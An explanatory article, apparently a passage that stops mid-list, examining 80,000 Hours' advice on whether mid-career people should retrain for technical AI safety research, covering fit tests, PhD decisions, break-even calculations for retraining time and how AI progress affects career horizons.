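# 80,000 Hours' advice on whether career-changers should retrain for technical AI safety

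## What 80,000 Hours advises and how the advice has changed

80,000 Hours is a nonprofit that gives free advice on how to do good with a career. Its name refers to the number of hours in an average working life. It publishes articles and a podcast, runs a job board and offers one-to-one calls. Since 2016 it has ranked risks from artificial intelligence (AI) as the top problem to work on. Its audience includes students and career-changers, meaning people with an established career in another field who are considering a move into AI safety. Career-changers must often decide whether to retrain as technical researchers.

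By January 2026 the organisation had received about £45 million in donations, according to 80,000 Hours' *Our donors*. More than £20 million came from Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker formerly called Open Philanthropy, whose main funders are Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Coefficient Giving is also the largest funder in the AI safety field, as 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety*, written by a former Coefficient employee, discloses at the top. One donor therefore pays for much of the advice and for much of the field it points people towards, though that doesn't make the advice wrong.

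80,000 Hours gives most of this advice in career reviews, which are articles that each assess one career path: its impact, its drawbacks, who suits it and how to enter it. The most relevant review is *AI safety technical research*.

### What the work is

Technical AI safety research is scientific and engineering work meant to stop AI systems from behaving dangerously. The main worry is misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims its developers did not want. A second is that people will misuse capable systems.

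Most of the research falls somewhere between empirical and theoretical. Empirical researchers experiment on current AI models. They might test whether a model can deceive people, study its internal workings to explain its behaviour (interpretability), or design safeguards that would hold even if the model were unsafe (control). They do a lot of programming and engineering in machine learning (ML), the method behind current AI, in which software learns from data. Theoretical researchers reason about future systems, mostly with mathematics. They look for a property that a safe algorithm should have, then try to design algorithms with that property or ways to check for it. Many spend their time proving theorems. There are fewer jobs in theoretical research than in empirical research.

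80,000 Hours also distinguishes between research leads and research contributors. Leads propose projects and set direction, and usually have a PhD. Contributors carry out the projects, often without a PhD, and in empirical work many of them are software engineers. 80,000 Hours thinks that leads probably have more impact in general, but that how well a person suits a role matters more than whether it is a lead or contributor role. The jobs are in AI companies, universities and nonprofits, mainly in the San Francisco Bay Area and London.

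Two terms recur in the advice. Personal fit is how well a person is likely to do in a particular role compared with others who might take it. Career capital is the skills, connections, credentials, character and savings that put someone in a better position to have an impact later.

### The current answer

80,000 Hours recommends technical AI safety research to people who are well suited to it, and thinks it may be the best way for them to have a social impact. It does not advise career-changers in general to retrain. The main requirement is a quantitative background, which need not be in computer science or ML. A strong software engineer can apply for empirical contributor jobs straight away, and someone very strong in maths or theoretical computer science will probably suit theoretical work. Everyone else can consider many other roles, including in policy, operations and communications.

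The review's wording varies on how strict the quantitative requirement is. The list of drawbacks includes the need for a strong quantitative background without qualification, but the section on fit adds "generally", and the section on learning maths includes courses for people without a quantitative degree. Someone who has never programmed may still be a good fit if they can break problems into logical parts, test hypotheses and attend closely to detail. The most natural reading is that people without a quantitative degree face an obstacle, but should do something else only if they lack the aptitude.

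80,000 Hours has seen "exceptionally talented people" move into technical AI safety from other quantitative fields in under a year, but it warns that others may need several years. It also warns that jobs are hard to get, partly because the field has too few managers. It adds that good technical solutions may be hard to find and that some of the work could do harm, for instance by speeding up AI development.

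### From a student syllabus to a full review

The early advice focused more on academic study. The ML researcher Jan Leike wrote *AI safety syllabus* (2016) for undergraduates in mathematics and computer science, and for people in other disciplines who were thinking of moving into AI safety. The reading list covered textbooks on ML, statistics, reinforcement learning and game theory, and, less centrally, formal logic. Leike called a PhD "usually a prerequisite" for a research job. Google's year-long residency was open to anyone with a science or engineering degree, but Leike judged it harder to get into than a top graduate school. This advice came close to ruling out the move for a forty-year-old with a mortgage. In April 2024, 80,000 Hours added a note that the field had changed substantially and pointed readers to newer courses.

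In November 2018, 80,000 Hours published *ML engineering for AI safety & robustness*, a guide by the Google Brain engineer Catherine Olsson that offered engineers a shorter route into the field. Researchers could now approach some safety questions with coding experiments, so some teams wanted software engineers. The guide accompanied a podcast episode with Olsson and Daniel Ziegler. According to the episode's description, Ziegler got a job at OpenAI after about six weeks of preparation, whereas a PhD might have taken six years, and he thought many others could do the same. These two cases are encouraging, but two is a small number, and both people already had related training. Olsson had left a PhD in computational neuroscience, and Ziegler had left one in ML.

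A short career review from before 2023 kept both the research and engineering routes, and made research the more academic one. The usual first step towards leading research at a top centre was a PhD in machine learning at a good school. Engineers could instead take a master's degree or train in industry, and computational neuroscientists might not have to return to study at all. A career-changer's prospects therefore depended heavily on whether they wanted to lead research or support it as an engineer.

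80,000 Hours published the full review in June 2023 and updated it in August 2024. It draws heavily on a step-by-step guide by Charlie Rogers-Smith, which 80,000 Hours credits. The review further reduced the emphasis on a PhD, which was still practically the default for research leads but unnecessary for many jobs, and a contributor could work up to a lead position. It also included rough tests that people could try on themselves before committing years to the path. These tests were probably the most useful change for career-changers because they shifted attention from people's degrees to what they could already do.

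Very little of the advice has changed since. Set beside the text that 80,000 Hours posted in 2023, the version online in August 2026 has newer names for organisations, a longer list of podcast episodes and some newer courses, but the guidance on background, PhDs and ways in is nearly word for word the same. Some of the facts have aged badly:

- The estimate of about 300 people working on technical approaches to existential risk from AI dates from 2022. It was always loose, with a 90% confidence range of 76 to 536 full-time equivalents. *Field Building Analysis*, an online summary that cites a 2025 study of the field's growth, has about 600 technical and 500 non-technical staff. The two counts may not use the same definitions, but a reader who takes 300 as current is probably too low by half.
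- The salary figure of $222,000 is for 2020, and it isn't a figure for safety researchers. It is the median compensation of software engineers in the San Francisco Bay Area, from a pay-comparison site that the author visited in January 2022. 80,000 Hours guesses that AI roles often pay more and that academic ones pay less.

The review also still describes transformative AI as plausible by the end of the 2030s, which is later than the date 80,000 Hours now uses elsewhere. 80,000 Hours has put newer material in separate articles, such as a list of 67 resources for learning technical AI safety, published in June 2025.

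### Governance moves above technical research

In April 2024, 80,000 Hours still ranked technical AI safety research first on its list of top career paths. AI governance and policy, which is work on the laws, institutions and company rules that shape how AI is built and used, ranked second. The two swapped places that August.

80,000 Hours' *Updates to our research about AI risk and careers* lists nine reasons for the swap, several of which concern demand. The number of governance roles was growing especially fast, governments seemed more ready to act than a few years before, and 80,000 Hours knew of many people with technical track records who were choosing governance because they expected to make a bigger difference there. Experts were increasingly keen on "technical AI governance", which uses technical expertise to shape policy, for example on how to test models for dangerous capabilities.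 Policy jobs inside AI companies also seemed more important than before.

Other reasons were that governance was the less developed field and that the AI industry was visibly pushing back against rules meant to reduce risk, so sensible policy might need more advocates.

The remaining reasons concerned problems that technical work cannot solve alone. Better alignment methods don't stop a government or a terrorist group from misusing AI, and they don't settle how to treat digital minds that might suffer. A company under competitive pressure may not adopt a safety method unless rules require it. Researchers may also need more time than the race between companies allows, and getting that time requires policy.

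These last arguments would hold in most years. The arguments about demand give weaker support for a lasting ranking, because hiring and government attitudes can change quickly, and 80,000 Hours put no numbers on any of them. It also stressed that technical research would still be the best option for many people and that the boundary between the fields is blurry.

The swap mattered less for individuals than it sounds. 80,000 Hours ranked paths by expected impact while "holding personal fit for each fixed", that is, as if the reader would be equally good at all of them, which hardly anyone is. It added that the best openings in a lower-ranked path will often be better than most of those in a higher one. The August 2024 change gave a physicist who writes good code and dislikes meetings no reason to change plans, though it may have given one to a civil servant halfway through a linear algebra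 course.

80,000 Hours has since dropped the numbered order. As of June 2026, its *Top career paths* page lists more than 20 guides without ranks and labels six of the paths "Key bottleneck": AI safety fieldbuilding (getting more people to work on the problem), grantmaking, pandemic prevention, US electoral politics, scaling organisations and technical governance. Technical safety research is on the page without the label. On *How to use your career to mitigate AI risk*, last modified in September 2026, the site menu still lists governance first and technical research second, but nothing there presents the order as a ranking. 80,000 Hours still recommends technical research, but it no longer ranks the path second and it marks other gaps as more pressing.

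### The turn to advanced AI, and the 2026 book

In 2025, 80,000 Hours decided to focus its new work on helping people work on the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do almost any job a person can do at a computer. It thought AGI could plausibly arrive by 2030, much sooner than most of its staff would have predicted five years earlier. Few people were working on the risks, and laws and norms could still be influenced. Existing articles on other causes would stay online, but the organisation would do little or no new research into careers unconnected with AI. The job board would still list other kinds of jobs, but with a higher bar for including them.

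One commenter on the announcement objected that a trusted careers service covering many causes would be very hard to replace, and asked 80,000 Hours to launch the AI work under another name. A staff member replied that a separate site was still possible, but that the existing one did not reflect how urgent the organisation believed AI to be. The objection has some merit for career-changers who haven't yet settled on AI. They can still read the older articles on subjects such as global health, but Probably Good, a careers charity that 80,000 Hours mentioned as an alternative, may be a better source of new ones. Even after the change, 80,000 Hours did not think that everyone who wants a high-impact career should work on AI.

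Within AI, the advice has widened beyond technical research. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder who published a book also called *80,000 Hours* in 2026, said on the organisation's podcast that people too easily equate AI risk with the alignment problem and conclude that only technical researchers can help. He said more technical researchers "would still be great". But when 80,000 Hours asked organisations it considers impactful about their worst talent shortages, many named operations, which includes management, hiring, accounting and finding offices. Todd also saw large shortages in communications and policy, and thought it "very possible" to enter such roles within a couple of months without a background in AI.

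Todd recommends a method that involves no long retraining. Career-changers take a short course on the field, pick a broad way of contributing, ask people at likely employers how their own skills might help, and apply widely for jobs and fellowships. In any spare time, they make something to show employers. If they get no offers, they spend a year or two learning a useful skill in another job, or help from their current job.

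Todd said that 80,000 Hours had seen lots of people make dramatic career changes within months, but he gave no success rate and said many of the jobs are very competitive. Experience from another field may not be enough on its own. According to 80,000 Hours' *Scaling organisations making AI go well*, even a candidate with an impressive CV will probably need to learn about AI safety before landing a senior operations role.

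In late November, the podcast host Rob Wiblin was blunter in *Feel powerless about AI risk?* (2026). He wrote that switching to full-time work on AI risk is "fantastic" for those who can do it, but that most people can't. The article is about what they can do instead.

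## How to test whether technical research suits you

80,000 Hours thinks that once someone has found a few promising paths, personal fit is often the most important thing left to weigh. 80,000 Hours' *Personal fit*, an article it stopped updating in 2023, gives the reason as a formula:

total impact = average impact of the option × personal fit

Fit here means a person's long-term productivity in the job divided by the average for the other people likely to take it. Someone half as productive as that average would therefore achieve half as much in the job, however important the job is.

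This matters because output varies so much between people. 80,000 Hours' *How to find the right career for you*, a chapter of the current career guide, cites a study of several fields in which the top 10% of performers made about half of the contributions and the bottom 50% made about 15%. The older article gives a milder example, in which the top 30% of people in a job produce twice as much as the average. In that case, a job where someone would reach the top 30% can be a better choice than one where they would be average, even if the second job is up to twice as valuable in general.

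In the career review, 80,000 Hours says that choosing a well-suited path probably adds more impact than a delay takes away, because roles and people differ so widely and nobody knows when transformative AI will arrive. It was writing about PhDs, but the same reasoning applies to any long retraining.

Even employers are bad at predicting who will do well, and 80,000 Hours acknowledges that some of the spread in output is luck. Its career guide reports a meta-analysis of hiring methods in which the best predictor, structured interviews, had a correlation of 0.42 with later job performance, accounting for only about 18% of the variation. Samples of the actual work scored 0.33. Years of experience in a relevant field scored 0.07, which is mildly good news for career-changers. 80,000 Hours concludes that people should try the work and talk to those who do it, since introspection and career quizzes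 are worse predictors.

### The tests for each role

The review has a rough test for each main kind of role. All of them date from 2023 or earlier.

The test for research engineers comes from a 2022 hiring post in which DeepMind, Google's AI lab, said its safety teams would probably interview anyone who shared their interests and could "reproduce a typical ML paper in a few hundred hours". Reproducing a paper means rebuilding its experiment from the published description and getting similar results, so the test covers reading research, writing ML code and debugging it. It needs no degree, and DeepMind did not expect engineers to have a PhD. But at ten hours a week, 300 hours takes about seven months of evenings, which rules out a lot of people with children, whatever their ability.

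For software engineers, the review relies on *AI Safety Needs Great Engineers*, a November 2021 post by an employee of Anthropic, an AI company that also does safety research. The post's test is whether someone could, within a few weeks, add a feature to a major ML library or fix a serious bug in one. These libraries, such as PyTorch, are shared code that many researchers use to build neural networks. The author liked the test because it closely resembled the daily work of Anthropic's engineers. It measures skill with large, unfamiliar codebases, and it excludes nearly everyone who has not already worked as a programmer. Every engineer then at Anthropic had been a great software engineer before moving into AI safety.

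80,000 Hours made this test sound harder than it was. Its section on fit changed the feature to a "complex" one and the bug to a "very serious" one, though a later section of the same review keeps the milder wording. 80,000 Hours also left out the second half of the test, which was to give a nuanced and well-considered answer when asked about AI and the future.

Commenters on the post found the test vague. One pointed out that a useful contribution requires knowing a library's shortcomings, and suggested that employers publish a hard practice problem instead. The author replied that attempts to define great engineering more exactly had missed what mattered. That may be true, but career-changers still have to guess at the answer to a hypothetical question. In a more useful reply, the author said that someone who knows multivariable calculus, linear algebra and probability needs a few months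 of full-time work before a lack of ML knowledge stops being their main obstacle. Without the maths, the path is longer and harder to predict.

For theoretical research, the review asks whether someone could have entered a top-10 PhD programme in maths or theoretical computer science if they had aimed their undergraduate degree at it. This measures mathematical ability, but at 45 it is a question about a person who was 20. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that was open to hiring theorists with no research background as of 2023, looked for things that people can check today:

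- creativity, such as ideas for solving open problems in the field
- experience of designing algorithms, proving theorems or making concepts precise
- broad knowledge of maths and computer science
- a lot of previous thought about the alignment problem.

80,000 Hours also suggests testing this directly by spending 10 to 100 hours reading about one topic, then about as long again trying to come up with new ideas on it.

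Most research leads have a doctorate, so the test for that role is in effect the test for getting into an ML PhD. To enter a top-20 programme, an applicant probably needs something like a first-author paper at a workshop and a third-author paper at a major conference. (The review's summary gives this bar for the top 10, so it is approximate.) Publications show that someone can finish research, but they also depend on having had a supervisor and, according to 80,000 Hours, on a fair bit of luck. Hardly any career-changer from outside research will have them, so lacking them is only weak evidence that someone couldn't do the work.

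### What employers ask for now that AI writes code

The engineering tests assume that a person writes the code. Tristan Hume's *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations* describes how quickly that assumption failed at Anthropic. Hume designed a timed take-home test for performance engineers, who make AI systems run faster, and more than 1,000 candidates completed it. The test worked well at first, and Anthropic hired several of its best engineers through it straight from their undergraduate degrees. Then Claude Opus 4, one of Anthropic's own models, outscored most applicants in the same time. Hume revised the test, but Claude Opus 4.5 matched the best human result within the two-hour limit. The next version used strange programming puzzles unlike anything in the job, and candidates could still use AI.

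Hume says the engineers still have plenty to do, but their work has shifted towards hard debugging, designing systems, checking that they are correct and simplifying the code that Claude writes. Self-tests need to change too, because a career-changer can hand much of a paper replication to an AI model, and a working result then shows little about their own ability. They can learn more from whether they can explain each choice, predict what a change will do before running it, and find the mistakes the model left.

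Interviews by MATS Research, which runs a mentoring programme for new safety researchers, support this. In late 2025 it spoke to 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. They reported that senior engineers catch badly designed AI-generated code, while juniors often accept it and build something that others must rewrite. They expected less demand for junior technical work within two to five years, and more for research taste, a sense of which questions are worth pursuing. MATS presents these findings as a synthesis of impressions, so the dates are guesses, but they suggest that the old tests now demand too little judgement.

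Current job adverts call for experience as well as ability. Google DeepMind's *Research Engineer, AGI Safety and Alignment* (2026) requires at least three years in software development, ML engineering or ML research, plus experience of working with research teams. This formal requirement is only partly comparable to the 2022 test, which was an informal encouragement to apply. Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment* (2026) calls for significant software, ML or research engineering experience, some empirical AI research and some familiarity with safety work, but does not require formal credentials.

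Training programmes are more open than jobs. Anthropic's research fellowship, a four-month placement with a mentor, requires no PhD, ML experience or published papers, though Anthropic does want evidence that applicants can do research. Successful fellows have come from physics, mathematics and cybersecurity. A strong software engineer can still apply directly for a job, but a physicist who has only recently learned ML probably has a better chance with a fellowship.

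### A cheap order for someone starting from nothing

Few people should begin with a few hundred hours on a paper. The review's advice on learning the basics also works as a series of cheaper tests:

1. Write some Python, the main programming language in ML. A complete beginner can write a program in under 20 minutes that reminds them to take breaks. After a free beginners' course, build something small.
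2. Do exercises in calculus, linear algebra and probability. 80,000 Hours thinks the maths generally matters much less than programming and practical ML, and that people learn it by solving problems more than by reading explanations.
3. Train a small neural network. The review's author started with one that recognised characters from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits.
4. Take a short course in AI safety. 80,000 Hours' *Want to upskill in technical AI safety?* (2025) has a newer selection than the review.
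5. Spend one to four weeks on a project, such as replicating part of a paper, and put the code or a write-up online.
6. Ask people who do the work, and preferably people who hire for it, what they think of the result.

A course mainly tests interest. 80,000 Hours' *Survey results* (2025) reports answers from 38 leaders of organisations. Courses by the training organisation BlueDot came first among the programmes they recommended. Several leaders said that a course or fellowship could teach an otherwise skilled person enough about AI safety and what an organisation is trying to do, but that a course is not enough for technical research. They also strongly urged applicants to publish their work, because employers need to see that applicants can do the work.

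80,000 Hours recommends getting outside feedback early. Before any projects, the career guide suggests reading for a few hours, talking to someone in the field and then a friend, and then talking to three more people and reading a book or two. This takes less than 30 hours in total. The review adds that anyone planning to spend more than about 100 hours replicating papers should first get feedback on which ones to choose. Because single opinions are unreliable, 80,000 Hours suggests averaging the views of at least five experts. It also recommends applying for jobs as an experiment, since employers have seen many people succeed and fail.

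### When to continue and when to stop

80,000 Hours advises people to stop testing when their best guess has stopped changing or the time they set aside has run out, but it doesn't say what results from these steps would show that technical research suits them.

Speed of improvement is probably the best guide. The career guide recommends comparing it with that of people with similar experience, because it is likely to predict long-term success better than current skill does. Someone who can fix errors in the third month that they couldn't have fixed in the first has good reason to continue, even if they are still far from passing DeepMind's test. They should seriously consider other roles if they have finished a project and had feedback but still cannot get unstuck without help, especially if they also dislike long hours of debugging and several experienced people have doubts.

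Early frustration is weak evidence that technical research doesn't suit someone. Code usually fails the first time, and 80,000 Hours warns that people can come to enjoy work after they get good at it. It also finds that many people struggle to learn without structure or a mentor. Someone who has stalled while studying alone should try a taught course before concluding that the subject doesn't suit them.

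80,000 Hours says it would never recommend a high-impact job that someone would be bad at. But its advisers also meet many people who underrate themselves, and it warns in its career guide against reading too much into a few early failures. DeepMind wrote in 2022 that applicants often overestimated what it was looking for, and Anthropic urges people in its advert not to rule themselves out too soon. Employers have an incentive to say this, because they gain from a larger pool of applicants, while the applicants do the extra work of applying.

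Both warnings hold if they apply to different decisions. An application or a weekend project takes little time, so people who are unsure should lean towards trying. They need stronger evidence before committing to two years of retraining or taking a job that someone else would do much better.

### A product manager's test

Cameron, interviewed in 80,000 Hours' *How three mid-career professionals found work in AI safety*, had a master's degree in aerospace engineering and ten years' experience as a product manager for financial data. The job involved some database programming early on, but later it was mostly planning and managing other product managers. In August 2023 Cameron decided to move into AI safety and had an advice call with 80,000 Hours, with technical research as a key focus.

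In early 2024 Cameron took BlueDot's technical alignment course and kept working on the course project after it ended. They enjoyed it, but it showed they were "technically very rusty" and perhaps not the right person for research. Cameron then began applying for different roles. In January 2025, 17 months after the decision and after about 20 applications in all, they became a research manager at MATS, supporting other people's projects. They now do similar work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body.

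The project was not a conclusive test of Cameron's research ability, since rusty skills can be regained and Cameron regrets not pushing harder or finding a collaborator sooner. But the decision also depended on what else Cameron could do well. Cameron says that managing people and projects has been useful in the new work, while their limited technical experience has not been particularly relevant. In terms of 80,000 Hours' formula, Cameron was probably worse than the average recruit at research but better at management, since many colleagues had come straight from universities.

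The 17 months are a poor guide to how long testing takes. Cameron had a new baby, would not leave London and wanted only permanent jobs, which ruled out fellowships and grants. 80,000 Hours also chose three people who had succeeded, so readers can't tell from the article how many others made 20 applications and got nothing. Cameron thinks they could have moved faster, and the dates support this, because the course that changed their plans came about six months after they had decided to move.

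## How long to retrain, given your age and the pace of AI

Testing aptitude takes weeks or months of spare time. Retraining can take from six weeks to eight years. How much time retraining is worth depends on what someone already knows, how many useful working years they have left and what they could do if they didn't retrain.

### Routes of different lengths

The best-known short route is Daniel Ziegler's six weeks of study before he joined OpenAI. *How to get good at something useful*, a chapter of 80,000 Hours' 2026 career guide, describes him as just out of college and already able to code when he started. 80,000 Hours thinks the short preparation sped up his career by at least several years, and that anyone can apply the same principles.

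Ziegler's own account, in *PhD or programming?* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018), is less encouraging for a beginner. He had a computer science degree from MIT and had done strong undergraduate research in formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to show that software works correctly. Stanford had admitted him to an ML PhD although he had almost no ML experience. He went on leave after two weeks, took a couple of months off, and then began preparing for OpenAI's interview. He and a housemate worked from a list of about 50 papers on deep reinforcement learning, in which neural networks learn by trial and reward. They read one or two a day and implemented a handful, and Ziegler sometimes worked 12 hours a day.

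Ziegler therefore spent the six weeks adding one branch of ML to several years of experience in programming and research. He also said that he got pretty lucky and was in a privileged position to be able to spend a couple of months trying. Even at eight hours a day, six weeks is 240 hours, which would take nearly six months for someone who can study ten hours a week.

Catherine Olsson, the other guest on that episode, guessed that most software developers could make a similar move, though she admitted she was going out on a limb. She thought the main obstacle was time, and suggested that people who can't take three months off ask their manager to let them use ML in their current job. She also advised people to write down a study plan and show it to someone who does the work they want to do, because half of it may be unnecessary. The advice about study plans is still good, but her optimism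 about hiring may be out of date, since she was speaking when OpenAI's safety team had about six people and had just opened a position for a software engineer with no ML experience.

Matt Beard, an 80,000 Hours adviser, thinks that efficient and driven people from many backgrounds can move into AI safety within three months. Zershaaneh Qureshi, a host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, recommends Beard's plan in the notes to a May 2026 interview with Benjamin Todd. His estimate covers AI safety jobs in general, including policy, communications and operations. Many of these jobs require a good understanding of the field but no research skills, so the estimate does not imply that a lawyer could become an ML researcher in three months. Beard also says that people without relevant experience may first need a year in an intermediate job. Cameron, the product manager, took 17 months to find work.

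An engineering job takes longer but pays a salary. 80,000 Hours thinks the best way to become a good ML engineer is to get a job as one, and that working as a software engineer at a big technology company or a promising startup is good preparation. A year may be enough for some roles, though Google DeepMind's current advert requires three years of relevant experience. Someone who spends those years in industry and never gets into AI safety still has a well-paid profession.

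A PhD takes four to six years. Applicants may also need a year or two as a research assistant to get the publications and references that ML programmes expect. A 40-year-old who needed both would finish between 45 and 48.

### What age changes

80,000 Hours gives two reasons in its career guide why building skills is most valuable for the young. They have more years left to use what they learn, and work skills usually grow fastest from about 25 to 35. The evidence for the second reason is mostly about earnings. In the American data that 80,000 Hours cites, pay grew by 6.5% a year between 18 and 24, 3.3% between 25 and 34, 1.9% between 35 and 44, and 0.1% between 45 and 54. But these figures largely reflect people getting better at work they already do. They are weak evidence of how fast a 45-year-old would improve at something new, and beginners of any age have a lot of room to improve.

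The guide also has rough ages of peak output for several fields:

| Field | Age of peak output |
|---|---|
| Pure mathematics, theoretical physics, lyric poetry | Around 30 |
| Psychology, chemistry | Around 40 |
| Medicine, history, philosophy, novel writing | Around 50 |
| Business, politics | 55 |

The last row is weaker evidence than the others because it gives the average age of chief executives at large American companies and of first-term presidents, which shows when people hold top jobs rather than when they do their best work. The table has no figure for ML, but 80,000 Hours observes that peaks come earlier in conceptual fields and later in experimental ones, so age is probably less of a handicap in empirical safety research than in theoretical research. Even for theory, the averages come mostly from people who started young, so they can't separate the effect of being 50 from that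 of having spent 25 years on the same subject.

Age also limits a person's career horizon, the number of years in which their work can still make a difference, but AI may limit it more. Someone of 50 who plans to retire at 67 has 17 years left, and someone of 30 has 37. If both expect AI to leave them only ten years in which their work can make a difference, they have the same horizon, and the younger one has no more time to make up for a year spent studying. Age then matters mainly because experienced people usually give up more valuable work to study. Todd similarly told Qureshi that a new graduate and a senior government official shouldn't time their careers in the same way, because they have very different leverage now.

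80,000 Hours applied similar reasoning in February 2025, when a software engineer close to 50 wrote in for advice. The engineer had more than 20 years' experience, had contributed to a few publications and was starting a PhD in computer science. They asked whether to continue, switch to a PhD on AI, apply for engineering jobs or leave the work to the next generation. In *Ask a career advisor*, 80,000 Hours' adviser Sudhanshu replied that they would "pretty much never" tell someone to leave it to others. Sudhanshu suggested first trying to work directly on the problem, for example as an engineer on safety research or in security for AI models, because that was probably a lower-commitment test than a PhD. If it didn't work out, the engineer could stay on the PhD.

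This is good advice for that person, but it depends far more on their 20 years of software engineering than on their being nearly 50. The column offers no advice to someone like a history teacher of the same age, who couldn't apply for those jobs.

### When retraining pays for itself

The career guide gives a simple calculation for someone with a horizon of only five years. If they spend one year retraining and are 30% more productive for the other four, they produce 4 × 1.3 = 5.2 units of work, slightly more than the 5 units they would have produced by starting straight away.

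Todd gave an example with a smaller gain in *Your Biggest Lever*, a May 2026 interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast. He said a year spent becoming 20% more productive would make up for the lost work in roughly four or five years, so it was worth doing even with a five-year horizon. That is slightly too generous. After a year of retraining, four years at 1.2 times the original output would produce 4.8 years' worth of work, compared with 5 without retraining. Retraining would break even only with a six-year horizon.

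The sum is easy to generalise. (The formulas, and the figures that follow from them, are the author's illustration and not something 80,000 Hours has published.) Let *T* be the career horizon in years, *d* the years spent retraining and *g* the gain in productivity afterwards, so that 0.3 means 30%. Starting now produces *T* units. Retraining first produces (*T* − *d*)(1 + *g*), which is more than *T* only if

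*g* > *d* / (*T* − *d*)

Retraining can also fail. If it succeeds with probability *p*, and failure means going back to the old level of productivity, the condition becomes

*g* > *d* / (*p*(*T* − *d*))

This is the gain needed to break even when success is certain:

| Time retraining | 5-year horizon | 10-year horizon | 20-year horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six weeks | 2% | 1% | under 1% |
| Three months | 5% | 3% | 1% |
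| One year | 25% | 11% | 5% |
| Two years | 67% | 25% | 11% |
| Five years | impossible | 100% | 33% |

Three months of study is worth trying on almost any view of the pace of AI. Whether two years is worthwhile depends heavily on the time horizon. If the chance of success is one in two, every figure doubles. The career guide's example is worthwhile only if the chance of success is above 83%.

The baseline for judging retraining is the best role open to the person now, which may be much better than their current job. Suppose an accountant at a chain of shoe shops wants to reduce risks from AI, and a safety organisation would hire them this year to run its finances. Two years of learning ML must then lead to something a good deal better than that job. Comparing it with the shoe shops would make nearly any amount of retraining look worthwhile. If no useful role is open, the baseline is close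 to zero and a long course is much easier to justify.

Part-time study can also reduce the gain needed to justify retraining. If the accountant took the finance job and kept up half their normal output while studying for a year, the gain needed on a five-year horizon would fall from 25% to 12.5%. Studying while still at the shoe shops would save money but would not reduce the gain needed, because that job contributes nothing to the goal.

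The formula treats all years as equally valuable, which they may not be. In a note to the guide, 80,000 Hours acknowledges that a single horizon is a simplification and suggests averaging the answers for several scenarios. It adds that the calculation differs between careers. Communicators and movement builders have more reason to start early because their results compound. In alignment research, the total amount of work done before AGI arrives matters most.

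Todd uses "horizon" to mean the years in which someone can do the most good, not the date of AGI. Those years are probably the ones just before and after AGI, and he thinks everyone should plan over at least five or ten years. If the later years of that period matter most, someone who spends the first year training gives up less impact than the table suggests.

### How much research AI can already do

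The sum also assumes that new skills keep their value. In ML, AI systems are learning some of the same skills, and quickly.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures the length of the tasks they can do by how long those tasks take skilled people. In METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that this length is doubling about every 3.6 months on largely software tasks. In March 2025, the best models succeeded half the time on tasks of about an hour. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with answers that METR can check. If the trend continued for another year, that would grow tenfold to about 270 hours, close to the few hundred hours that DeepMind allowed people in 2022 for reproducing an ML paper.

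Models are weaker where the work needs judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train models by trial and reward most easily where a computer can check the answer, as in coding and maths, but choosing a research direction is much harder to score.

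Results from inside OpenAI are also uneven. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46% of the research tasks staff gave them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a finished model for its users).

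These results fit the shift from junior technical work to research taste that hiring managers described to MATS. A large part of routine ML programming may be automated before a two-year course ends, but this doesn't prove that research jobs will disappear. Todd told Qureshi that partial automation often raises both pay and employment. He gave the example of radiologists, who spend only about a third of their time analysing images, so software that reads scans makes them more productive without replacing them. The comparison holds only while AI leaves a substantial part of the job to people.

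AI may also be shortening the career horizon. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI is speeding up the company's research. According to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the central estimate is that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's contribution probably explains most of the increase. METR had unusually good access, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the estimate properly.

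Forecasters' AI timelines still differ by decades. The *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026) from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, says that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports a survey on when AI will outperform strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, assuming that it does so this century. The median answer was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, who are people with strong forecasting records.

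These forecasts are less contradictory than they look, because the institute asked about a much broader milestone and ran its poll in April and May, before most of the evidence above. But they suggest very different career plans. To make up for the lost time, a year of retraining needs to make someone 50% more productive if the horizon is three years, but only about 4% if it is 24 years.

### Whether to do a PhD

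In Wiblin and Harris's *Jan Leike on how to become a machine learning alignment researcher* (2018), Leike, by then a researcher at DeepMind, still recommended a PhD to would-be researchers, though not necessarily to engineers. He cared about the skills more than the degree. He said that people who tried early on to do independent safety research tended not to succeed, and that many rushed to start safety work and spent too little time building skills.

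In its technical review, 80,000 Hours was still fairly relaxed about the delay, writing in a heading that the PhD decision "doesn't depend (much) on timelines". It cites personal fit and uncertainty about when transformative AI will arrive, along with reasons specific to PhDs: PhD students can do useful research, the first couple of years in any career go largely on learning the basics, and dropping out is relatively easy if AI turns out to be closer than expected.

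The career guide is more cautious about delay in general. In it, 80,000 Hours says that someone who expects AI to change everything within five years should have a much stronger reason to delay their impact. It doesn't withdraw the older advice on PhDs, but the two pieces of advice are hard to reconcile. The review treats transformative AI as plausible by the end of the 2030s, which was about 15 years away in 2023. A five-year PhD then had to make someone 50% more productive to make up for the lost time. With a horizon of ten years it must double their productivity, and with seven it must make them three and a half times as productive.

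Todd plans around three scenarios, and a PhD has different prospects in each:

- **AI automates AI research within one to four years.** Several years of progress then happen in a year or less. Someone who starts a PhD in 2027 is still a student when this happens.
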